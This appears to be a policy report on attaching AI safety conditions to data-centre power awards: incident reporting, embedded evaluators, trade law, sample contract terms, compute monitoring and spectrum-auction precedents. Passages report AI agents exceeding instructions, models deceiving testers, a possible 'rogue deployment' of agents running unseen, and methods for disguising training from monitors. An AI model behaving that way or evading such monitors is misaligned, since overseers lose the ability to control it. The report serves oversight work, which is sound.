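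The reporting term should also cover AI agents that exceed their instructions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, 2026), reports that such cases came to light every week or two from late August 2026. Many of them might not meet California's test of deception and increased catastrophic risk. The term would need some limit, such as covering only cases where an agent reaches a system that the developer had meant to keep closed to it. Otherwise, the authority would receive a report every time an agent misread a request.

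Reporting costs little compared with guarding a site, because a large data centre already has a control room that keeps a log day and night. Detection is a bigger difficulty, because companies can report only the incidents they notice. A developer with poor monitoring will file very few reports even if it is honest, which officials could mistake for a good record. Officials can check for this by comparing the reports with the site's logs once a year, or by staging a harmless break-in and seeing whether anyone reports it.

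### What an operator could notice

The laws in the table put the duty on developers. Some places have separate rules for operators, such as Singapore's new licence. In the EU, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires data centre companies to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. A host outside the EU could copy that timetable.

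An operator would probably notice a forced door, a missing drive, an unknown device in a server rack or a contractor in the wrong hall. It would notice fires, cooling failures and sudden changes in power use. If it also runs the site's network, it might see an unusual flow of data to an unfamiliar address.

The data centre operator would be much less likely to notice a careful theft of model weights over the network. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 minutes. A thief could send them at a hundredth of that speed and still finish in less than a day, and the extra traffic would be hard to see at a site that serves many customers. Many colocation customers also buy their network links from someone else, so the operator sees none of their traffic.

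The operator also could not tell that an employee of the developer had misused a valid password, that a model had deceived its testers, or that a customer was using the model to plan an attack. Only the developer, or sometimes the cloud company, has those records. A host that put the whole reporting duty on the operator would therefore learn about physical security breaches but very little about AI incidents.

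The operator and the tenant should each report what they can observe to the host's cybersecurity agency. A utility or land agency wouldn't know what to do with a report of stolen model weights, and it has an interest in keeping the site running. The contract also has to override any confidentiality clause between operator and tenant that would forbid a report.

### Three depths of evaluation access

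Testing through an interface is the shallowest kind of evaluation access. Evaluators send the model questions or tasks and study what it does, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. This is comparatively cheap, and evaluators can do it from another country. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as hacking, deception and laboratory work.

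Testing only the finished model can also miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo tests models for deception and would like more of this work, so it isn't neutral, but an evaluator who sees only the final model can't inspect the months of development before it.

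Deeper access also lets evaluators examine unreleased models and private information about how the company uses them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had this kind of access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing. METR probably could not have reached that conclusion by testing only public products.

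Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

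OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developer, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
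- Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests during a six-week visit, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The evaluators see what OpenAI agrees each task needs. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

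Even when evaluators have deep access, outsiders may learn less if the company controls what is published. Both companies sought a large say in what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing. A host that received only the public version would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

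A developer that already admits evaluators voluntarily would lose little by promising a host that it will continue, and the promise would protect the host if the developer later changed its mind. Admitting a new team chosen by the host is a much bigger request, and 50 MW is unlikely to persuade the developer to agree.

### Whether a small host has the evaluators

Singapore and Canada each have a national AI safety institute, but British Columbia and most other states, provinces and cities that control land or power don't have their own. Building one would cost a modest amount compared with the value of a large site. METR (2025) said it could make good use of about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. If standard electricity cost $60 per megawatt-hour, a 20% premium on the electricity used by a 50 MW site running at full load would raise about $5.3 million a year, enough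 to fund one such line of work.

Hiring the people is harder, because a small host would compete for them with AI companies and larger governments and might need them for only a few weeks a year. The host would also have to keep the results secure, since a list of ways to get a model to help with a biological weapon is itself dangerous.

Britain's experience in 2026 suggests caution about relying on another country's institute for evaluations. Its AI Security Institute has long tested leading American models before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in early September, which raised fears in Britain that only the United States would conduct such reviews. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the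 United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The interruption seems to have been short. Britain's AI minister said in October that early access would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A government answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*) says that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But its access depends on the companies' cooperation, and the White House has shown that it is willing to intervene. A small host that used the institute's results would indirectly depend on the same goodwill.

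The contract also has to give the buyer the right to a confidential copy of evaluation reports. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, a letter with the same title). If a parliamentary committee in a country with its own respected institute has to ask twice, a provincial utility shouldn't expect to get such a report by asking after the award.

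The most practical option for a small host is to publish a list of acceptable evaluators, including government institutes and independent organisations. The developer picks one and arranges the test, and the evaluator sends the host its conclusions and a statement of what it could not examine. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. The host could follow that principle by collecting a fixed fee from the developer and paying the evaluator itself.

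### Source code clauses in trade agreements

A developer might object that evaluation access breaks trade law. Many recent trade agreements bar governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of letting it sell or use its software in the country. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from making companies hand over trade secrets in return for market access.

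Testing through an interface should raise no problem, because the evaluator never sees the code. The agreements don't settle whether model weights count as source code, but they probably don't in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them as instructions. The clauses matter most for embedded evaluators. OpenAI gives its assessors access to internal resources that include source code, and a government that demanded the same access would be much closer to what the agreements forbid.

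The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Singapore, Canada, Japan and Britain, has a source code clause that protects software owned by a person or company of another member. The United States isn't a member, so the clause doesn't protect software owned by an American company, though it might protect software owned by that company's British subsidiary. The clause covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and allows source code terms in "commercially negotiated contracts". A utility could argue that its supply agreement is such a contract, but the argument is weaker if bidders had to accept the term without negotiation.

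The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement is a more serious constraint on British Columbia, because it protects American companies. It has no mass-market limit and no exception for commercial contracts, and it extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code. But it lets a regulatory body require access for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. This exception would probably cover an examination of one named model, but it might not cover permanent access for a team of evaluators. BC Hydro would also struggle to present itself as a regulator of AI.

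Singapore has more freedom with American developers because its free trade agreement with the United States, which dates from 2004, has no source code clause. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore founded with Chile and New Zealand, has none either. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and Britain do have one, with exceptions for regulators, and might still protect a model owned by an Australian or British company.

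All this assumes that a condition on electricity counts as a condition on using software. A host could reply that the developer can still use its model anywhere else in the country. That argument is reasonable for a small award but weak if the host controls nearly all the suitable power. General exceptions for public safety and national security might also apply. A developer can't bring a claim under these clauses and would have to persuade its government to do so, but the US government has already shown an interest in who tests American models. The simplest precaution is to ask for tests and written evidence, and to request source code only when a regulator is investigating a particular problem.

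### Sample terms for a 50 MW award

These terms are for a host that has a cybersecurity agency ("the agency") but no evaluators of its own. A "covered model" is one that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A 50 MW site full of GB300s could perform that many in about six days. The duties on developers apply only if the operator passes them on to its tenants.

1. **Site security.** Before each hall opens, the operator gives the agency an independent assessor's report that its physical security, staff vetting, equipment checks and building networks meet SL3. The assessor repeats the review every year and may test the site without warning.
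2. **Weight security.** Before it trains or stores a covered model at the site, the developer gives the agency an independent report that its own controls meet SL3, including those on copies elsewhere. It adds a dated plan for reaching SL4.
3. **Operator's incident reports.** The operator tells the agency within 24 hours of discovering unauthorised entry, tampering, missing equipment or a suspected attack on its network. It sends a fuller account within 72 hours and a final report within a month.
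4. **Developer's incident reports.** The developer tells the agency within 72 hours if it has reason to believe that someone has stolen or gained unauthorised access to a covered model's weights, or that such a model has escaped its controls, even if no harm has followed. It also sends the agency a copy of any report about a covered model that it files under another jurisdiction's AI law.
5. **Evaluation.** Before releasing a covered model that it trained or runs at the site, the developer gives an evaluator from the host's published list at least three weeks to test it, including a version without safeguards. For a model that it uses internally for more than three months before release, it arranges an earlier test as well.
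6. **Results.** The evaluator sends the agency its conclusions in confidence and says what it could not examine. The developer may correct factual errors but may not withhold a conclusion. It pays a fixed fee to the agency, which pays the evaluator.
7. **Source code.** Nothing in these terms requires a company to hand over source code. A regulator with legal authority may ask to inspect it for a specific investigation and must protect it from disclosure.
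8. **Updates.** Every two years the agency may replace the measures required for SL3 with a newer published version, giving the companies 12 months to comply.

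## Who the conditions bind: operators, cloud tenants and model developers

Four of the eight sample terms put duties on the developer, which may have no contract with the host. If the winner is a colocation company, as in all four of Singapore's August awards, the host can fine that company or cut its power, but neither penalty gets the developer's model tested.

### From the operator to the user

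Suppose a colocation operator wins 50 MW and builds a data centre. A cloud company leases most of the halls and fills them with its own servers. A developer rents the servers to train a model, then sells access to the model to users, such as a bank that builds a customer-service tool on it.

| Company | Security | Incident reporting | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Building, power and cooling systems | Break-ins, tampering, missing equipment | None |
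| Cloud company | Servers, internal network, separation of customers | Attacks on its systems, misuse of accounts | Can supply computers for a test, but not the model |
| Developer | Model weights, software, staff access | Stolen weights, models that escape controls | Full |
| User | Its own accounts and application | Harm it notices in use | None |

Only the developer can meet all three conditions, but it is further from the host than any other company except the user. A good cloud company doesn't make up for a careless developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that a security-conscious cloud company and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

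When a company fills several roles, as Google does when it trains models in its own data centres, the host's terms should cover the company's own use of its computers as well as the computing it sells to customers.

### How a flow-down clause works

A flow-down clause obliges a company to impose the same duty on its own customers. The developer's duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours would pass down the chain like this:

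1. **Award term.** The operator promises the host that it will lease space only to tenants that accept the reporting duty and agree to pass it on.
2. **Lease.** The cloud company accepts the duty for any model of its own and promises to put it in its contracts with developers. The operator gets the right to cut off power if the cloud company doesn't.
3. **Cloud contract.** The developer accepts the duty, and the cloud company gets the right to suspend its account.
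4. **Developer's duty.** When the developer discovers a theft, it reports directly to the host's cybersecurity agency.

The developer reports a theft directly, without going through the intermediaries, but any penalty for hiding one has to pass through them. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so if the developer hides a theft, the host has a claim against the operator, the operator against the cloud company, and the cloud company against the developer. The operator and the cloud company would each have to penalise their own customer, perhaps their largest one. English and Singaporean law let a contract give a named outsider the right to enforce a term, so the lease and the cloud contract could both name the agency. A short agreement between the developer and the host would be simpler still.

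### Where the chain breaks

Confidentiality is the most common obstacle. A cloud company may refuse to tell the operator who its customers are, since the operator also deals with rival cloud companies. The host can avoid this problem by having the cloud company give the names to the agency instead. The operator then needs only a certificate that the cloud company has done so.

Leases and framework agreements that predate the award are harder to deal with, because the operator can't add a duty to them without the customer's consent. Even a new building may be covered by such an agreement if a large customer reserved space before construction or signed one agreement for all of the operator's sites. If the host publishes its terms before bidding opens, operators can at least avoid making promises that conflict with them.

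A foreign developer may have no staff or property in the host jurisdiction, which makes a fine hard to collect. Its own government may also object to outside testing, as the White House did when it asked American developers to hold models back from British evaluators. The host's practical remedy is to have the service cut off. The lease and the cloud contract must therefore allow a cutoff without compensation, or the operator and the cloud company will hesitate to carry it out.

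A cloud company can't demand a security audit from everyone who rents a few servers for a weekend. Even 5,000 GB300s would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations, the sample terms' threshold for a covered model, so a customer that rents them for a week can't train one from scratch. But it could bring in a model it had trained elsewhere. Asking each large customer to declare which models it will train or run would cover both cases with little effort.

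### Proposals to regulate through compute providers

The idea of using these intermediaries comes from research on compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, argues that authorities can regulate AI through its hardware because they can detect and count the hardware and deny access to it, and because only a few companies make it.

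A year earlier, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had proposed applying a banking rule to American cloud companies. Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Cloud companies would do the same for customers whose use of compute passed a threshold, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. The scheme was partly a response to a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on renting, because a cloud company can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip.

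Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of its use, verifying what customers tell regulators, and denying service to customers that break the rules. They consider record keeping and denial of service highly feasible, because providers already do both for business reasons. But a provider can't currently verify that a developer ran a particular evaluation without looking at the customer's code and data, so its assurance can't replace the evaluator's report.

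These proposals mainly concern companies that sell computing power, and a colocation operator has fewer records to offer.

The US government took up customer identification in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The reseller requirement would have worked like a flow-down clause. The department believed that many providers and resellers already collected the information, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule was still not in force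 that March, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Customer checks remained in individual chip deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration made these checks a condition of access to more computing power, country by country or case by case.

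Customer checks became a general requirement for many overseas data centres on 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

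Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 1 MW. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, and data centres that already serve one have 90 days to get a licence. A regulator can reach existing customers this way, but a host that relies on an award term usually can't.

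The rule is about customers' nationality and requires no security audit or model evaluation. But it gives operators and cloud companies outside the United States a strong reason to find out who is using their chips. A host could ask for the same information.

### What an operator can learn without reading data

An electricity meter already gives a rough idea of how much computing a tenant can do. A tenant whose equipment consists of GB300s and draws 20 MW has about 10,000 of them, which could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, enough to train a covered model. A cloud company can make a better estimate from its bills, which record how many chips each customer used and for how long.

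Neither estimate shows what the chips were doing. Training and inference (running a finished model for users) produce different patterns of power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review article, describes training as a fairly steady load over days or months that can fall towards idle within seconds and recover just as fast. The load from inference varies more randomly with users' requests.

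*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter on the whole facility could detect AI training. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. The paper's software follows that rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

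This method suits a colocation operator best because it needs no access to the servers. But the power data came from a simulation in which one job accounted for 90% of the peak load. At a site with many tenants, the operator would probably need a fast meter for each hall. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

A cloud company can use readings from the chips to detect hidden AI training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest type of disguise when the software had not seen that type before. The method also depends on whoever controls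 the servers reporting the readings honestly, so the host couldn't rely on it to check the cloud company itself.

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on a single chip. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. An operator would need the tenant's permission to put such a sensor inside a server.

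Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to check a customer's own declaration. The software learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. On one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 25,000 chips would produce about 2,800 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to look for unusual behaviour across many chips at once. A customer could also cheat by running some training while the inspector records the declared work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest ones made the software miss one form of hidden training entirely.

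Monitoring network traffic may add less information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, finds that monitoring devices are much easier to install between servers than between chips, but reveal less there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, points out that training and inference can look alike inside a server because both divide work among chips.

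A host also can't use these methods to judge how dangerous a tenant's model is. A tenant may be training a small, harmless model or only running inference on a dangerous one. Power use doesn't reveal which model it is, whether anyone has tested it or whether someone has copied the weights. Monitoring is therefore more useful as a check on what tenants declare. A host could require a declaration from any tenant whose equipment draws more than 1 MW, since 1 MW of GB300s could perform 10^25 operations in about 230 days. If a tenant declared only inference and its meter showed weeks of training, the agency would have good grounds to ask for an explanation.

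### Privacy, trade secrets, liability and trust

The privacy objection is the easiest to answer. Heim and colleagues want checks only on the few companies that use enough compute for frontier AI, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people much more than companies. A 1 MW threshold would still cover some banks, hospitals and universities, but they could declare their work without handing over anyone's personal data.

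Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Power readings show when a developer is training and roughly how much, which a competitor would like to know. Detailed measurements can reveal far more, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' structure and weights. A host that installed sensitive probes to enforce a security condition might therefore create a new way to steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp's own method worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a much slower sensor might be enough. A facility meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal even less, and is the safer choice for an ordinary award.

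An operator may also fear liability for things it couldn't have known. The 2024 US proposal would have required cloud companies to report certain training by foreign customers if they had "knowledge" of it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this included awareness that such training was highly probable, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. The standard discourages deliberate ignorance but leaves companies unsure how much they must check. A host can reduce that uncertainty by listing the required checks and protecting any operator that carries them out and reports honestly. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate could lead to many customers being wrongly accused, so an alarm should lead to questions before anyone cuts the power.

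The hardest objection to answer is that customers may not trust a data centre whose operator reports on them. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad. They recommend common international rules and privacy standards developed by industry, so that customers gain little by switching. A single host can't set international rules, so it can only keep its demands narrow, publish exactly what the operator passes on, and accept that some customers will still prefer a site without monitoring.

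### Bids that name a developer

A host could shorten the chain of contracts by admitting only bids in which a developer is a party. The developer would sign the award agreement, so the host could enforce the weight-security and evaluation terms against it directly. Officials could also judge the developer's security record before choosing a winner, and bidders would compete on the conduct that matters most.

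Requiring a developer's signature would reduce the number of bidders, because colocation operators often bid years before they know their tenants, as British Columbia allowed them to. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so each could demand easier terms from the operators that need its signature, or join several bids at once and weaken the competition. An operator could also sign up a minor developer just to qualify. The named developer may leave when its chips wear out, while the building and its grid connection last for decades, so the host would still need a flow-down clause to bind whoever comes next.

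A better rule for most sites is to let operators bid alone but forbid them to admit a covered model until its developer has signed an agreement with the host. A developer can refuse and go elsewhere, but this would leave the operator with empty space, so the operator has a reason to press for the signature. An operator that expects many refusals will also offer less for the capacity. Where a company plans a site for one known developer, as at Saline, the host can ask for the developer's signature with the bid. At a colocation site, the host could give points to an operator that already has a developer's signature.

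## What spectrum auctions show about conditions

None of the competitions described so far has led to a signed award with AI safety conditions, so there is little direct evidence of how bidders would respond or how firmly officials would enforce the terms. Governments have much more experience with radio spectrum, the frequencies that phone networks use to carry calls and data. Like grid capacity, spectrum is scarce and the state controls it. Governments license parts of it to companies for a fixed period, usually with public duties such as covering rural areas. If a company neglects those duties, the government can in principle take the licence back.

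### Two unusual conditions in one auction

In early 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,099 licences at around 700 MHz. It had divided the frequencies into five blocks and attached special conditions to two of them. Whoever won the C block had to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice, a duty known as open access. The winner of the D block had to work in partnership with public safety groups to build a network that emergency services would share.

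The FCC set a reserve (minimum) price for each block. The reserves and bids in the table come from the FCC's *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Closes* (2008). The last column shows the bids for each block divided by its width in MHz (12 for A and B, 22 for C, 10 for D and 6 for E) and by about 285 million people, the census count at the time.

| Block | Licences | Special condition | Reserve price | Highest bids | Bids per MHz per person |
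|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 176 | None | $1.81 billion | $3.96 billion | $1.16 |
| B | 734 | None | $1.37 billion | $9.14 billion | $2.67 |
| C | 12 | Open access | $4.64 billion | $4.75 billion | $0.76 |
| D | 1 | Shared public safety network | $1.33 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.17 |
| E | 176 | None | $0.90 billion | $1.27 billion | $0.74 |

The C block sold for about 2% more than its reserve price, with Verizon Wireless as the main buyer. The top bid for the D block was little more than a third of its reserve price, and the FCC kept the block.

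Estimates of what open access cost the government, based on the price gap between the C block and the other blocks, depend on which block is used for comparison. The estimated cost is about $12 billion against the B block, $2.5 billion against the A block, and zero against the E block.

The blocks differed in too many other ways. The B block came in 734 small pieces, so a local company could buy one county's worth and a national company could fill gaps in its holdings. The C block came in 12 very large pieces, which few companies could afford. The E block was a single band, less convenient for two-way phone traffic than the paired bands in the other blocks. The FCC also kept bidders' identities secret during the auction, and the campaign group Public Knowledge credited the secrecy with much of the surge in prices. It may have raised prices more in some blocks than in others.

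The D block's failure is also hard to interpret. Its winner would have had to negotiate a network-sharing agreement with the public safety side after the auction, so it would have bid without knowing what the network had to include. A winner that defaulted would have owed any shortfall when the FCC next sold the licence, plus up to 10% of its bid. These terms would be enough to put off a cautious company. But Public Knowledge also wanted the FCC to investigate allegations about the conduct of Cyren Call, a company advising the public safety side.

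Even so, the contrast is relevant to the choice of safety conditions. The open access rule concerned the winner's own conduct and bidders could read it before they bid, whereas the D block winner depended on an outside body's cooperation on terms nobody had settled. Evaluation access could easily create the same problem if the host left the choice of evaluators, the depth of testing and the treatment of results for later negotiation. The earlier sample terms for a 50 MW award would avoid some of this uncertainty by listing the evaluators and the minimum testing time in advance.

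### A reserve price as a test of the condition

The FCC had a fallback in case the open-access condition proved too expensive. If bids for the C block had fallen short of the reserve price, it would have auctioned the frequencies again without the condition, according to Next TV's *Spectrum Auction Update*. It had a similar fallback for the B block, whose winners had to cover a share of their territory instead of a share of the population. If bids had fallen short there too, the FCC would have offered the licences again with population-based duties, which are cheaper to meet because people cluster in towns. Bids came to more than six times the reserve, so the FCC kept the stricter duty.

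A host could copy this by offering 200 MW with safety conditions and a published reserve price, and promising to reconsider the conditions if no bid met that price. Officials would have an answer to companies that predicted the conditions would deter every bidder, and would not have to guess the cost of the conditions beforehand.

The weakness is that a bidder that dislikes the condition has a reason to hold back and wait for the second auction. Holding back was risky in 2008 because there were 12 regional licences, bidding was secret and rivals might buy at the reserve price. It would be much safer in a contest for one site with three bidders. The method also encourages bids from companies that want the condition more than the asset. Next TV reported that observers expected Google, which favoured open access, to bid for the C block, if only to push the price past the reserve and lock in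 that condition. It is harder to think of a company that would do the same for AI safety, though a developer that already admits evaluators might like its rivals to be required to do so too.

The host also has to decide what to do if the conditions fail the test. The FCC left the D block frequencies idle while it considered its options, rather than immediately offering them again on easier terms. A host with an unused 200 MW connection would face complaints about lost jobs and revenue, and might find it hard to wait.

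### Open access after the sale

Verizon began running its fourth-generation network on the C block in December 2010. Free Press (2012), the advocacy group that complained to the FCC, says reports the following year revealed that Verizon had asked Google to disable tethering applications, which let a laptop or tablet use a phone's internet connection, in Google's app store. The request looked like a plain breach of the licence, under which Verizon could not "deny, limit, or restrict" customers' use of the applications they chose.

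The FCC investigated and reached a settlement with Verizon on 31 July 2012. Verizon agreed to stop the practice and pay $1.25 million, according to the Benton Institute's *Verizon Wireless To Pay $1.25 Million To Settle Investigation*. Community Networks' *Verizon Wireless Busted for Violating Network Neutrality* notes that the company called the money a "voluntary contribution" and did not admit breaking the rules. Techdirt's *Verizon Wireless 'Settles' With FCC For Blocking Tethering Apps* dismissed the settlement as a slap on the wrist because Verizon was already moving away from blocking tethering apps.

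The payment was about 0.03% of what the C block had sold for, which would hardly deter a company that expected to profit from a breach. Still, the condition worked in that customers ended up free to use the applications. The regulator had a specific rule to apply and didn't have to discover the breach on its own. Customers could see that an application had vanished, journalists reported it, and an advocacy group that understood the licence's legal terms filed a complaint.

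Fewer people would be able to notice a breach of a safety condition. A bank that uses an AI model can't tell whether the developer encrypts the weights or skipped an evaluation. The people most likely to know are employees of the developer, the cloud company or the operator, so a host would need to give them a safe way to report what they see. Publishing the award terms would also help. Free Press could compare Verizon's conduct with its licence only because the conditions were public. BC Hydro, however, intends to keep individual bids private.

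### Sweden's promises of near-total coverage

The US regulator wrote the conditions for its blocks. In 2000 Sweden instead let companies compete on how much they promised. It wanted to license four third-generation (3G) mobile networks and chose the winners on merit. *Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making* (Larsson, 2008) reconstructs the contest from the Swedish regulator's decisions.

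Ten applicants entered. The regulator first checked whether each had the money, technology and experience to build a network, and five failed. It then gave the other five points for how much of the population and territory they would cover, and how soon. It had avoided setting a high minimum for coverage because it feared discouraging applicants, as had happened in an earlier contest. Because coverage earned points, all four winners still promised to reach at least 8.86 million people, or 99.98% of the population, by the end of 2003. Telia, one of the country's leading mobile companies, lost and appealed unsuccessfully.

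The licences cost only about 100,000 kronor each in administration fees, while winners of Germany's auction in the same year paid an average of €8.5 billion per licence, according to IT World Canada.

Then the telecoms boom ended. *Between Daring and Deliberating* (Larsson, 2008) reports that by the deadline, the three companies still building had covered between 66% and 74% of the people they had promised to reach. The fourth, Orange, asked the regulator to revoke its licence after failing to get easier terms or permission to transfer it. The regulator did so in November 2004, and the remaining companies divided Orange's frequencies.

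The regulator's response to the other three was firm at first. In 2002 and 2003 it refused every request for more time, including Vodafone's request for a two-year delay, which The Independent's *Sweden rejects 3G delay for Vodafone* reported. Its resolve weakened once the companies had actually missed the deadline:

- **May 2004.** The regulator gave them until 1 December to correct the shortfall, accepting that slow building permits and military checks on masts had been beyond their control.
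- **December 2004.** Coverage stood at 84% to 86%. The regulator refused a three-year extension but lowered the signal strength that counted as coverage in thinly populated areas. This saved the companies up to a quarter of the cost of the remaining network.
- **January 2005.** It gave them another month because the conditions had changed, although the change was in their favour.
- **June to October 2005.** It held off issuing an order while it considered a request to use a different technology, which it then refused.
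- **July 2006.** Coverage was 93% to 94% by the old measure and 98% by a newly relaxed one, without a single extra mast.

One of the shared networks reached the promised coverage in December 2006, and the other companies reported reaching theirs by June 2007. Counting from the award, they took about twice as long as they had promised. The regulator never imposed a fine, though the law allowed it to order a company to comply and to set a penalty large enough to force compliance.

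Larsson doesn't accept slow permits as a full explanation, because they can't account for the missing coverage in some parts of the country. He suspects that the regulator quietly went easy on an industry in trouble. He concedes that the result may have been the best available, since a bankrupt phone company would have been no use to anyone. But he objects that the process was unpredictable and unfair to the other applicants, because the winners didn't have to keep the promises that had earned them their licences. The companies that best predicted the lack of penalties gained the most.

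When the regulator circulated its draft rules, Europolitan, one of the eventual winners (later Vodafone's Swedish business), asked for clear penalties for missing the coverage deadline, to discourage inflated promises. The licences set no such penalties, and Europolitan then made the highest possible promise itself.

A host that awards points for safety would run the same risk. An operator could win by promising to reach SL4, RAND's security level for defence against leading state hackers, within two years, and then say that it could not find suitable staff. Officials would have to either punish the company or admit that the contest had rewarded an unrealistic promise. It would help to cap the points for distant or very ambitious promises, and to write a fixed payment for each month of delay into the draft contract before anyone bids.

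### Auctions with the same duties for everyone

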